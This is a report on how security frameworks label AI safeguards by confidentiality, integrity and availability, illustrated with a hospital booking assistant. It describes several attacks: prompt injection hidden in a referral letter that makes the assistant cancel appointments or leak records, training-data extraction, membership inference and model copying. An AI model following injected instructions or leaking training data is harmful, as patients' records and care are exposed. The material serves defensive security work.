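Differential privacy and dual authorization have no marks for confidentiality, integrity or availability because CNSS labels only the controls in its baselines, so a blank row doesn't mean CNSS found that the control has no effect on these properties. CNSS does mark both controls as contributing to resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruption. A hospital that wants either control has to add it by tailoring and decide for itself which property the control serves.

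Even a good match can be looser than it appears. CNSS requires SI-10 to cover, at a minimum, all inputs to web, application and database servers, and any other input that might carry an exploit "toward executing some code or buffer overflow". (In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends more data than a program has room for, and the excess overwrites other parts of its memory.) The patient's message and the referral letter probably fall within that scope, since they reach the assistant through an application server. But a hospital could check both for malicious code, satisfy the requirement as CNSS wrote it, and still pass along an ordinary sentence asking the assistant to cancel tomorrow's appointments.

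### The Pentagon's guide

DoD's guide, published in July 2025, starts from threats. It covers AI systems in stages, from design and development through use to monitoring, and its appendix has two tables for each stage. One matches threats with mitigations, and the other lists security priorities as controls from CNSSI 1253. The priorities cover both the model and the infrastructure layer (the hardware and software the model runs on). DoD relies heavily for the threats on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

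Distinguishing the infrastructure from the model helps show who has to act. DoD notes that a model can inherit controls from the infrastructure beneath it. If the military hospital encrypts its disks, the model's team doesn't have to encrypt the weights again. But disk encryption doesn't limit what the model reveals in a reply, so the team can't rely on inherited controls alone.

DoD expects confidentiality and integrity to be the main concerns for many AI systems, but adds that some also need availability because soldiers depend on timely information. Each system's owner sets the exact levels and decides which of the recommended controls are appropriate and feasible. CNSS is stricter, and doesn't let organisations drop a baseline control just because it is hard to carry out.

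A threat and a property label answer different questions, and a reader can get both by using the two documents together. The steps are:

1. Find the threat in DoD's guide and note the code of each control that DoD recommends against it.
2. Look up each code in CNSS's tables and see which properties have marks.
3. Check the columns for the system's own levels. If one of them has an "X" or a "+", the control is already in the baseline, and DoD's guide gives a reason to put it in place carefully.
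4. If all three are blank, treat the control as an addition, and write down which loss it should prevent on this system.

Suppose a team chooses SI-10 to counter an instruction planted in a referral letter. CNSS marks SI-10 for integrity, and the military hospital already has to have it at I-H. The team should still ask what the planted instruction could do. If it could make the assistant disclose a record, SI-10 also protects confidentiality, even if the CNSS table doesn't show that. The CNSS label is a good first guess for an AI system, and the team can check it against the threat.

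### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is developing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay adjusts a control baseline for one kind of technology or use. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, writing one involves picking controls from the catalogue, changing them where a technology has unusual risks, adding advice on how to apply them, and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

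NIST renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The project still covers generative models, predictive models, agents and AI developers, and NIST did not alter documents it had already issued. The new abbreviation can confuse readers because SI was already the code for System and Information Integrity. SI-10, for example, is still about checking input, not superintelligence.

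The work is behind schedule. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to publish a draft for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for a workshop. NIST (2026) planned five reports: NISTIR 8605 on methods, 8605A on predictive AI, 8605B on generative AI, 8605C for developers and 8605D on agents. Drafts of 8605 and 8605A were due by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. In October 2026 the project page still had the January outline and listed neither draft. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources.

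The hospital assistant would need 8605B, because it uses a language model, and 8605D, because it acts on the appointment system. The outline is about predictive AI, with one example program that forecasts equipment failures and another that screens job applicants, but it shows how NIST intends to describe a control. Each entry has the control's code and name, whether the moderate baseline includes it, the stages of the model's life it applies to, any assumptions, advice on tailoring, and the code of a relevant attack. NIST proposes no field for confidentiality, integrity or availability, although the project page describes protecting those three properties as the overlays' purpose.

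NIST assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact and that its owner has already put the moderate baseline in place. The assistant doesn't fit that assumption because its overall level is high. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it. The mismatch may matter less than it seems, because six of the outline's 11 example controls are outside the moderate baseline and, according to CNSS's tables, none of the six is in NIST's high baseline either. A veterans' hospital would have to add all six whether its assistant was moderate-impact or high-impact.

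The outline lists 48 further candidates. They include encryption at rest, integrity checks on software and information, differential privacy, input validation, output filtering and denial-of-service protection, so six of the hospital's seven controls have a counterpart there. The seventh, human confirmation, does not, though NIST might well include it for agents, which can do damage by acting on their own.

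### Attacks as a substitute for labels

The overlay entries have no property field, but their attack codes partly indicate which property is at risk. The codes come from NIST AI 100-2e2025, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which groups attacks by the attacker's goal. Codes beginning with 01 mark attacks on availability, which in this taxonomy include poisoning that makes a model less accurate overall. Codes beginning with 02 mark attacks on integrity, including evasion, where an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, and poisoning aimed at particular results. Codes beginning with 03 mark attacks on privacy, which is close to confidentiality and covers both copying the model and recovering its training data. The taxonomy has separate groups for supply-chain attacks and, for generative models, misuse.

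The table sets these groups beside CNSS's marks for eight of the 11 examples.

| Control in the outline | What the attack codes point to | What CNSS marks |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Availability | Confidentiality and integrity |
| SA-11(2), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | Availability, integrity, supply chain | All three, at high only |
| SA-15(1), Quality Metrics | Integrity | None |
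| SA-15(8), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | Integrity | None |
| SC-5(3), Denial of Service: Detection and Monitoring | Privacy | Availability, moderate and high |
| SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Privacy | Confidentiality, all levels |
| SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands | Integrity | None |
| SI-4(2), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Privacy | All three, moderate and high |

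Only SC-7(10) matches exactly. AC-6 and SC-5(3) do not overlap at all, and the reasons differ.

NIST and CNSS seem to agree on how AC-6 protects a system. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and each service its own identity, with access only to the data it needs, so that fewer people and programs can tamper with what the model learns. CNSS would call such tampering a loss of integrity, but NIST's taxonomy calls it an attack on availability if it makes the model perform badly overall. A hospital that counted its availability controls would therefore get a different total under each publisher's definitions.

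SC-5(3) is harder to interpret. Its attack code is for model extraction, and monitoring for unusual numbers of queries is a sensible way to catch someone copying a model. That would support treating rate limits and similar controls as protecting confidentiality. But NIST's advice on this control is mostly about corrupted data and poor performance, including a model that overloads itself by retraining without limit. The code may be a mistake in an early outline.

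Three of the eight have no marks from CNSS, and SA-15(1), on quality metrics, may be the most useful of them. NIST suggests that developers set benchmarks for how well a model resists known types of attack, review the model against them periodically, and not deploy a model that falls short. This comes closer than any other entry to requiring a measured strength. NIST lets each organisation choose the benchmark and passing score, so two hospitals could both meet the requirement with models that differ greatly in how often attacks succeed.

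## How international and industry frameworks label AI controls

A private hospital can use an international standard or an industry framework instead of either of the US government's procedures. ISO labels controls by confidentiality, integrity and availability, while OWASP uses these properties to label the threats that controls counter. Google maps its controls to named risks and doesn't use the properties as labels. The same safeguard can therefore have different labels, or none, depending on which document the hospital uses.

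### ISO's property attribute

ISO's catalogue of controls, ISO/IEC 27002:2022, has 93 entries in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. The 2022 edition introduced searchable tags, such as #Confidentiality, which classify each control by five attributes. ISO defines one of these attributes, "information security properties", as a way of viewing controls by "which characteristic of information the control will contribute to preserving". Its possible values are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a control can have more than one.

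In the table below, the first three columns come from ISO, and the last explains how the control works.

| Control | Property | Type | How it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.11, Data masking | Confidentiality | Preventive | Hides names and other details from people who don't need them |
| 8.13, Information backup | Integrity, availability | Corrective | Lets the organisation restore damaged or deleted records |
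| 8.17, Clock synchronization | Integrity | Detective | Keeps timestamps consistent, so that investigators can put events in order |

Control type is another of the five attributes. Preventive controls are meant to stop an incident, detective controls act when one occurs, and corrective controls act afterwards. Roughly speaking, a preventive control lowers the probability of a loss and a corrective one lowers its size, but the tags don't show by how much.

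These three controls are unusual, because 79 of the 93 have all three property tags, including staff screening, physical entry and supplier agreements. Of the other 14, nine have one tag and five have two. If the hospital filters the catalogue for confidentiality, it rules out only six of the 93 controls, so a missing tag is more informative than a present one.

### What the tags leave out

The tags don't show how strongly a control protects a property. Data masking and non-disclosure agreements (6.6) both have #Confidentiality as their only property tag, although masking removes the names from a file and an agreement relies on people to honor it.

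The tags also don't show the conditions under which a system needs a control. CNSS's columns give one such condition, the system's impact level, but ISO leaves the decision to each organisation's risk treatment, the step in which it decides what to do about each risk. The tags don't show side effects either. The use of cryptography (8.24) has all three tags, including availability, even though a hospital that loses its encryption key loses access to its own records. Logging (8.15) also has all three, even though prompt logs gather patients' messages in one place.

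No attribute records whether anyone has tested a control. ISO has separate controls for testing, such as 8.29 on security testing in development and 5.35 on independent review. A hospital that follows them may gather good evidence about its input filter, but the evidence won't change the filter's tags.

A tag also depends on which entry the hospital picks. The nearest ISO entry to its output filter is probably 8.12, data leakage prevention, which ISO tags only for confidentiality. The nearest CNSS entry is tagged only for integrity.

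ISO presents the tags as examples. An organisation can ignore them, give a control different values or create its own attributes. ISO suggests, for instance, an attribute for risk scenarios, with nine events that include fraud, hacking and disclosure. The hospital could add an attribute for attacks on AI, with values such as prompt injection and poisoning, or one for the latest test result. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the standard and label the same control differently, so an auditor would have to ask who chose the tags.

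### OWASP's threats

OWASP's AI Exchange is a free online guide that more than 170 authors keep up to date. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* divides attackers' goals into disclosing, deceiving and disrupting, and derives six impacts from them. Each impact combines a property with an asset, so confidentiality of the training data is separate from confidentiality of the model, a distinction that ISO's tags don't make.

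OWASP then lists threats by the impact they have. The table below condenses its list of 18.

| Property and asset | Threats |
|---|---|
| Integrity of the model's behaviour | Direct and indirect prompt injection; evasion; poisoning of the training data; poisoning of the model during development, in the supply chain or in operation |
| Confidentiality of the training data | Disclosure in output; model inversion and membership inference; leaks during development |
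| Confidentiality of the model | Copying the model by querying it; theft in operation; theft during development |
| Confidentiality of the model's input | Leaks of input data |
| Availability of the model's behaviour | Exhaustion of the system's resources |
| All three properties, for any asset | Conventional attacks hidden in the model's output; other attacks on the running system; other attacks on the development environment and supply chain |

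(Model inversion reconstructs training data by querying the model, and membership inference finds out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.)

The first row goes beyond the official definitions of integrity, which concern information, because OWASP counts manipulating a model's behaviour as a kind of modification. When a referral letter manipulates the hospital's assistant, this definition treats it as a loss of integrity, even though no record or file of weights has changed.

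The list classifies prompt injection under integrity because its first effect is to change what the model does, but the model may then disclose a record. OWASP describes three conditions for such a leak: an attacker can get text into the model's input, the model has access to sensitive data, and it can send data out. The hospital's assistant meets the first two, and whether it meets the third depends on its tools and on who can see its replies.

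OWASP treats bad model behaviour as a loss of integrity if the attacker aims to deceive users, and as a loss of availability if the aim is to disrupt normal operations. Yet its list puts poisoning only under integrity. A hospital that notices its assistant getting worse may not know the attacker's aim, and so may be unable to apply the distinction.

### From threats to controls, and from there to ISO

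The OWASP AI Exchange has over 50 controls. Its chapter on attacks through a model's inputs, *Input threats*, gives each control an objective, advice on when and how to use it, its limitations and guidance on how it reduces risk. The entries have no field for confidentiality, integrity or availability. They list related standards, often with a note on how much of the control those standards cover.

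| OWASP's control | Matching ISO controls | OWASP's note on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | 8.15 and 8.16 | Covered fully, but without details on the patterns of AI attacks |
| Model access control | 5.3, 5.15, 5.16, 5.18 and 8.3 | Covered fully |
| Anomalous input handling | None | ISO and IEC standards don't cover it yet |
| Rate limit | None | ISO/IEC 27002 has no control for it |

The last two gaps may close. OWASP has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security.

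Model access control, which restricts who can send requests to the model, shows how to derive a property label from these documents:

1. OWASP lists the control as a defence against input threats in general.
2. Those threats include prompt injection, extraction of sensitive data, copying of the model and exhaustion of resources.
3. In OWASP's list of threats, prompt injection affects integrity, extraction and copying affect confidentiality, and exhaustion affects availability.
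4. Model access control therefore protects all three properties.

The first three steps are OWASP's. The fourth is an inference, since OWASP doesn't label the control itself. OWASP also matches the control to five ISO controls, and ISO tags all five for all three properties. This supports the same answer, but it is also an inference, because the tags apply to ISO's controls and not to OWASP's. The agreement is weak evidence, since five controls picked at random from ISO's 93 would all have all three tags about 43% of the time.

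The inference also leaves out how well the control counters each threat. Requiring a login keeps strangers from typing malicious instructions into the hospital's chat. It does little against a malicious sentence in a referral letter, because that sentence reaches the model during a session the hospital has authorised. OWASP acknowledges this limit and adds that an agent with valid credentials will still pass an authentication check after a prompt injection.

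The phrase "covered fully" can mislead for the same reason. It means that the ISO standard includes all of OWASP's control. A hospital could put all five ISO controls in place and still have an assistant that follows instructions in a letter.

### OWASP's guidance on strength

Some of OWASP's entries also help with estimating a control's strength. For a rate limit, OWASP suggests estimating how many queries an attack needs and working out the delay. If an attack needs N queries, the limit is r queries a minute per account and the attacker has k accounts, the attack takes at least

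N / (r × k) minutes

In OWASP's example, sending 10,000 queries from one account at one a minute takes about seven days, which may give defenders enough time to notice.

The number of queries an attacker needs varies greatly between attacks. OWASP estimates that evasion and model inversion take thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many if the attacker knows it fully. Prompt injection may take dozens or hundreds of attempts, but an attacker can often reuse a prompt that has worked elsewhere. An attacker who practises on a similar model may not need to query the target until the real attack. These are rough figures for planning, not results from a particular experiment.

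Suppose the hospital allows ten messages a minute per account. An attack that needs 10,000 queries takes nearly 17 hours from one account, but only 50 minutes from 20 accounts. Trying 100 injected prompts takes ten minutes, and a letter that works the first time isn't delayed at all. The hospital can't sensibly rate the limit's strength without naming the attack.

The limit may also be unsuitable for some systems. OWASP lists medical triage among the possible exceptions, because a limit could block a function that patients' safety depends on. A limit is easier to accept for an assistant that only books appointments, but the hospital would have to reconsider if patients began describing urgent symptoms to the assistant.

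OWASP recommends testing filters that look for anomalous input on normal use and setting the threshold where the rate of false alarms is still acceptable. Whether the filter is worth having then depends on how many attacks it detects, how much it slows the system and how much work it takes to build. Some attacks will get through at any reasonable threshold, because attackers can design their inputs to look normal.

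### Google's risks and the Cloud Security Alliance's domains

Google's *Controls* lists the 24 controls in the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). Google maps 16 of them to particular risks and seven to all risks. The risks for the remaining control, on policies and education for users, vary. Google also labels each control as being for organisations that create models, organisations that use them, or both. The list has no field for confidentiality, integrity or availability, although the description of one control, on secure tools for machine learning, mentions confidentiality and integrity.

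A named risk is more specific than a property, and it can clear up a disagreement between labels. Google maps output validation to prompt injection, rogue actions (an agent doing something it shouldn't) and two kinds of sensitive data leak. These risks cover the reasons for labeling the hospital's output filter for both confidentiality and integrity.

Google also splits access control into two controls. One limits who inside an organisation can reach models, weights and datasets, and addresses poisoning, tampering and theft of the model. The other limits who can use the finished application, and addresses denial of service and reverse engineering of the model. A hospital that rents its model from a supplier may need only the second, but one that fine-tunes and stores the weights itself needs both.

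Some risks are hard to translate into effects on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Google maps input validation only to prompt injection, which is a method of attack rather than a kind of loss. The hospital has to work out which losses are possible by looking at what its own assistant can read and do.

SAIF includes a counterpart to human confirmation, which had no marks in CNSS's tables. Google recommends that an agent get the user's approval before changing their data or acting on their behalf, and maps this control to the risks of rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. In the hospital's version, a clerk gives the approval. A patient may be better able to spot a wrong cancellation, but a clerk is more likely to know why a scan is urgent.

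The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which sorts controls into 18 domains. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) is the alliance's companion to the matrix for companies that develop models. Its audit and assurance entries give each control's specification, guidance for all providers and guidance for model developers, but they have no field for the security property the control affects. The matrix is a separate document and may have such a column.

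In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance asks for evidence that most labels lack. When an audit finds a weakness, it advises the provider to record security test results from before and after the fix, and suggests tracking how often the model passes security tests and whether false positives and negatives have fallen. Comparing these results can support a claim about a control's strength, but the provider collects them after an audit finding, so a control that has never failed an audit might have no such record.

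### The AI Security Map

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) connects controls to properties through the harm each control prevents. The researchers, at the Japanese company KDDI Research, surveyed existing papers and classified attacks that can compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. They then considered which other qualities of an AI system, such as explainability, would suffer and how the damage could reach individuals and society. They then matched each harm with its causes and defences.

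They found 13 negative impacts on information systems that involve the triad.

| Property | Negative impacts |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Leakage of training data; leakage of personal information; reconstruction of training data; leakage of information about the model; leakage of system prompts |
| Integrity | Manipulated output for specific inputs; worse performance after contamination of the training data; manipulated output under specific conditions; harmful responses |
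| Availability | Worse service because of misclassification; worse or interrupted service because accuracy keeps falling; worse service because of output manipulated under specific conditions; disruption from heavy use of the AI's resources |

The first three impacts under availability closely resemble the first three under integrity, and Kato and colleagues list the same defences for both, including detecting poisoned data. OWASP lists only one threat to the availability of the model's behaviour, resource exhaustion, but the difference is mostly one of classification.

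Kato and colleagues conclude from the map that attackers tend to target confidentiality. The map lists five impacts on confidentiality and four each on integrity and availability, but these counts can't support that conclusion. They depend on how finely the researchers divided the categories, and leakage and reconstruction of training data could easily have been one entry. The counts also don't show how often attacks happen.

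The map is more useful for tracing consequences. Kato and colleagues link three of the four integrity impacts and all four availability impacts to medical care, but none of the confidentiality impacts. These links are the researchers' judgments, and a hospital can add its own. It might link confidentiality to medical care, for example, because patients who fear a leak may withhold information that their doctors need.

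### Three controls in four frameworks

The table below shows how the frameworks label three controls. It omits the AI Controls Matrix because the audit and assurance entries in its guidelines have no property labels. ISO tags the controls themselves, while the other labels are inferred from threats, risks or impacts.

| Framework | Access control | Input filtering | Rate limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
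| ISO | All three | No control for anomalous input, according to OWASP | No control, according to OWASP |
| OWASP | All three | Integrity for a filter against prompt injection; all three for a filter against anomalous input | Confidentiality and integrity, with availability as an extra benefit |
| Google | All three, across two controls | Integrity, if the injection changes what the model does | No control with this name |
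| Kato and colleagues | Confidentiality and availability | Confidentiality and integrity, for "prompt checking" | Availability, for a "token limit" |

The frameworks come closest to agreeing on access control. Only the AI Security Map leaves out integrity. That omission is hard to justify because someone without access to the model or its training data has fewer ways to manipulate either.

OWASP, Google and the map all support an integrity label for input filtering. The map adds confidentiality because checking prompts can stop an attacker from extracting the system prompt. Kato and colleagues list prompt injection as a cause of personal information leaks, but they don't list prompt checking as a defence against them. An auditor who relied on the map alone would miss one of the hospital's main reasons for having an input filter.

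The frameworks disagree most about rate limiting. OWASP regards a rate limit on an AI system mainly as a way to slow attackers' experiments, with protection against overload as a secondary benefit. The map's label covers only availability, as does CNSS's label for denial-of-service protection. The labels differ partly because the controls aren't identical. A token limit caps how much text the model processes, but an attacker can still send thousands of short questions. A supplier could honestly describe the same rate limit as an availability control to one customer and a confidentiality control to another.

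If the hospital uses ISO's catalogue and wants to include its rate limit, it can write its own entry. Tagging the limit with all three properties would be defensible, but an auditor would learn very little from it. A more useful entry would include the limit of ten messages a minute per account, the main threat, which is the extraction of patients' messages, and the fact that the limit does nothing against a single malicious letter.

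## Confidentiality when a model can reveal what it learned

The usual test of confidentiality is whether an unauthorised party read the data. For a database, an auditor can often check this in the access log, which lists who opened which record. The hospital's assistant can pass this test and still leak patient data. Suppose the hospital fine-tuned the model on patients' past messages, including one in which a patient wrote about her HIV treatment. Later, a different patient asks the assistant a question, and the reply mentions the first patient's treatment. The log shows no unauthorised access, because the second patient was allowed to use the chat, the server was allowed to load the weights, and nobody opened the first patient's record.

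The official definitions cover this case better than the test does, because NIST and ISO both count disclosure to someone unauthorised as a loss of confidentiality, whichever route the information takes. The second patient was allowed to ask the question but not to see the information in the answer. So an auditor has to consider what people can learn from questions they are allowed to ask, as well as who can open the files.

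### Why protecting the files isn't enough

Encryption no longer helps once the server has decrypted the weights to compute a reply. Access control can limit who uses the chat, but it can't restrict a user to part of the model. A database stores each patient's record separately, so the software can fetch only the logged-in patient's record. Training, by contrast, spreads the influence of every message across the same weights, and every reply depends on those weights, so the hospital has no separate entry for each patient that it could restrict access to.

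*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) suggests some ways around the problem. A developer can leave confidential data out of training, or fine-tune on it and restrict the resulting model to people who are allowed to see the data. The first option is the safest for the hospital if it doesn't need to train on the messages. The second would suit a tool for the records department, but not a chat that is open to every patient.

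They also suggest checking that each answer contains nothing confidential, though they note that recognising confidential information is itself a task that needs AI. A filter that searches for copied names would miss a reply that reveals a diagnosis by mentioning a medicine. Commercial safeguards have let training text through before. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted varying amounts of book text from four commercial models, all since replaced by newer ones.

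### Extraction, membership inference and copying

Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. A reply that matches the training data doesn't prove memorisation, because a good model can also predict text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries written after its training ended. Over the next ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. Over 50 tokens, it reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the later ones, so a long match is much better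 evidence of memorisation.

Membership inference establishes that a record was in the training data without recovering its text, but membership alone can be confidential. If an HIV clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' messages, anyone who learns that a person's messages were included also learns that person's diagnosis.

In a strong version of the attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles when it processes that record. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack with over 4,000 reference models. The attack's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Under typical training, with one pass through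 the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. But training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The hospital's model may therefore be more exposed than the results for typical training suggest, because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could infer whether a record was in the training data and how easily an attacker could extract it. A supplier who has tested for one of these attacks can't assume the result holds for the other.

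In model copying, also known as model extraction, an attacker trains another model to imitate the first one's answers. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) lists it separately from membership inference. Each answer may be harmless, but the attack leaks the developer's work rather than a patient's secret. The American definition of confidentiality covers this because it includes proprietary information. Whether a copy counts as an unauthorised disclosure depends on the terms of use, since a supplier's contract may let customers train models on the answers.

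### A measurement on clinical notes

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) report the measurement closest to the hospital's situation in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 American family practices. They then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about a patient, had the model write a clinical note about that patient, and compared that note with the real ones.

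An attacker who knew only public facts, such as the patient's age and occupation, learned little. On average, 4.8% of the generated note matched the patient's real notes in runs of at least 30 tokens, and the attacker was barely better than chance at identifying sensitive diagnoses.

The results changed when the attacker knew the patient's name, date of birth and last visit date, as well as the provider's name and the practice's location, all of which could appear on an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained copied text, and those notes contained text from an average of 2.8 different real notes. The AUC for distinguishing patients with a diagnosis from those without it was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV.

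A model might reach a correct diagnosis from someone's age and sex alone, so Ronaghi and colleagues compared patients in the training data with patients outside it. For each of six diagnoses, they chose 200 of each. About half of each group had the diagnosis, and the groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. The average AUC was 0.22 higher for the patients in the training data when the model had the appointment details, but there was no difference when it had only public facts. The extra accuracy therefore came from training on those patients' notes.

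Some of the numbers overstate the harm. Template text, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient doesn't have, made up 36% of the copied tokens. The AUC covers only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. For HIV, about a third did, averaged over all levels of attacker knowledge. Ronaghi and colleagues chose training patients who had at least one sensitive diagnosis, left the names in, and tested the model without the further training that chat products usually get. They present the results as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how large they usually are. Still, a hospital that fine-tunes on messages with the names left in has a similar set-up, and many people can obtain a patient's appointment reminder.

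### What differential privacy promises

The hospital's third control, differentially private fine-tuning, rests on a formal guarantee. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for every set S of models that could result,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and a larger ε allows a larger change. If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference.

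The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition. With 100,000 records and a δ of 0.00001, it would publish one record on average. Ordinary private training doesn't fail like this, but the example shows why δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

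The meaning of ε is easiest to see in the pure case, where δ is zero. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the hospital trained on a certain record. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the model are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: how likely this model was with the record, divided by how likely it was without. Differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. An attacker who starts from even odds can therefore reach a confidence of at most

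e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 96.8% |

At ε = 1, the attacker is left with real doubt about whether a record was in the training data. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker who first thought this very unlikely to become nearly certain of it. These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other record, and real attacks usually reveal much less. But a supplier can sell both settings as "differentially private fine-tuning", and both would get the same confidentiality label.

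Villa and colleagues doubt that a useful model can have any such guarantee. They describe a game in which the attacker picks two candidate records, the trainer secretly uses one of them, and the attacker guesses which. They argue that if nobody can do better than chance, the model has learned nothing from its data, and a classifier trained this way couldn't tell a cat from a dog.

That is a good argument against requiring the attacker's advantage to be negligible, as cryptographers usually do. It is weaker against differential privacy with a modest ε, because small influences add up. In the pure case, adding k records can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, an attacker's confidence about one record can rise from 50% to at most 52.5%, yet a thousand records together can change the model completely. The model can therefore learn what many patients have in common without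 learning much from any one of them.

The same arithmetic weakens the guarantee for a patient who has sent 20 messages. If the supplier counts each message as a record and sets ε to 1, that patient's guarantee is only ε = 20, which is practically none. The hospital should therefore ask the supplier what it counts as a record, as well as asking for ε and δ. For fine-tuning on messages, a record should be everything that one patient sent.

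### What private training does in practice

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested how well differential privacy stops extraction. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, with each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model filled it in.

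Noor and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits each example's influence, without adding the noise. After ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.2-1B, they recovered at least half of the items that appeared ten times. With clipping alone, they recovered that share only of items that appeared 50 times. With both clipping and noise, at ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, they recovered nothing from any of the four models, even after 50 repetitions.

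This result is better than the guarantee ensures. Fifty copies of a phone number count as 50 records, so the formal limit for that number is very weak. The finding supports a claim about strength, but only for the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried. A different attack might do better, and the guarantee wouldn't rule that out at 50 repetitions.

Private fine-tuning also protects only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* (2025), which describes a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, points out that calling a model private after private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because the original training data remains at risk. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect a record that the assistant fetches while answering either, so it can't prevent a prompt injection from leaking one. It also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, although a copy made only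 from a private model's answers can't reveal more about the private training data than the guarantee allows.

### The cost in accuracy

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how private training affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an older model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of which the model couldn't have known about. They then asked it to write articles on those topics, and used software to split each generated article into single claims and check them against the real article.

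| Training | Average share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% |

At ε = 8, the model did no better on these topics than it did without fine-tuning. The drop at ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant on this set of articles, but human raters also found more unsupported claims at that setting. On science topics, which the model's earlier training had partly covered, the drop was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5% at ε = 8.

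Even at ε = 8, where an attacker's confidence about membership can in theory reach 99.97%, the noise may already have removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. A newer model or a larger dataset may reduce this loss, so the hospital should measure it on its own tasks. If private fine-tuning adds nothing, the hospital can leave the messages out of training and avoid the risk altogether.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that the private models stated false things in place of what they had failed to learn. The noise flattens the probabilities from which the software draws each token, so wrong continuations become more likely. A hospital that uses private training can therefore end up with fewer leaks but more false statements.

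### Three hard cases

The definitions agree when the assistant copies a paragraph from someone's record. They are harder to apply to the following cases.

| Case | NIST's and ISO's definitions | Extraction, as Cooper and colleagues define it | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant correctly guesses a diagnosis from what the user typed | No disclosure of the record | No | Allowed at any ε, since the record made no difference |
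| The assistant invents a plausible record for a real patient | No disclosure of medical facts, though real details mixed in can count | No | Allowed at any ε, unless the patient's data made the invention more likely |
| A secret from training appears in one answer in a thousand | Disclosure each time it reaches someone unauthorised | Depends on how many questions the attacker can ask | Allowed if the increase in probability stays within the bound |

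When a model correctly guesses a fact about a person, the result may look exactly like a leak from its training data. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a model trained on coded hospital records and found that it predicted HIV for a patient whose lab results included a very low count of certain immune cells. They regard that as sound medical reasoning. They were more worried when the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls.

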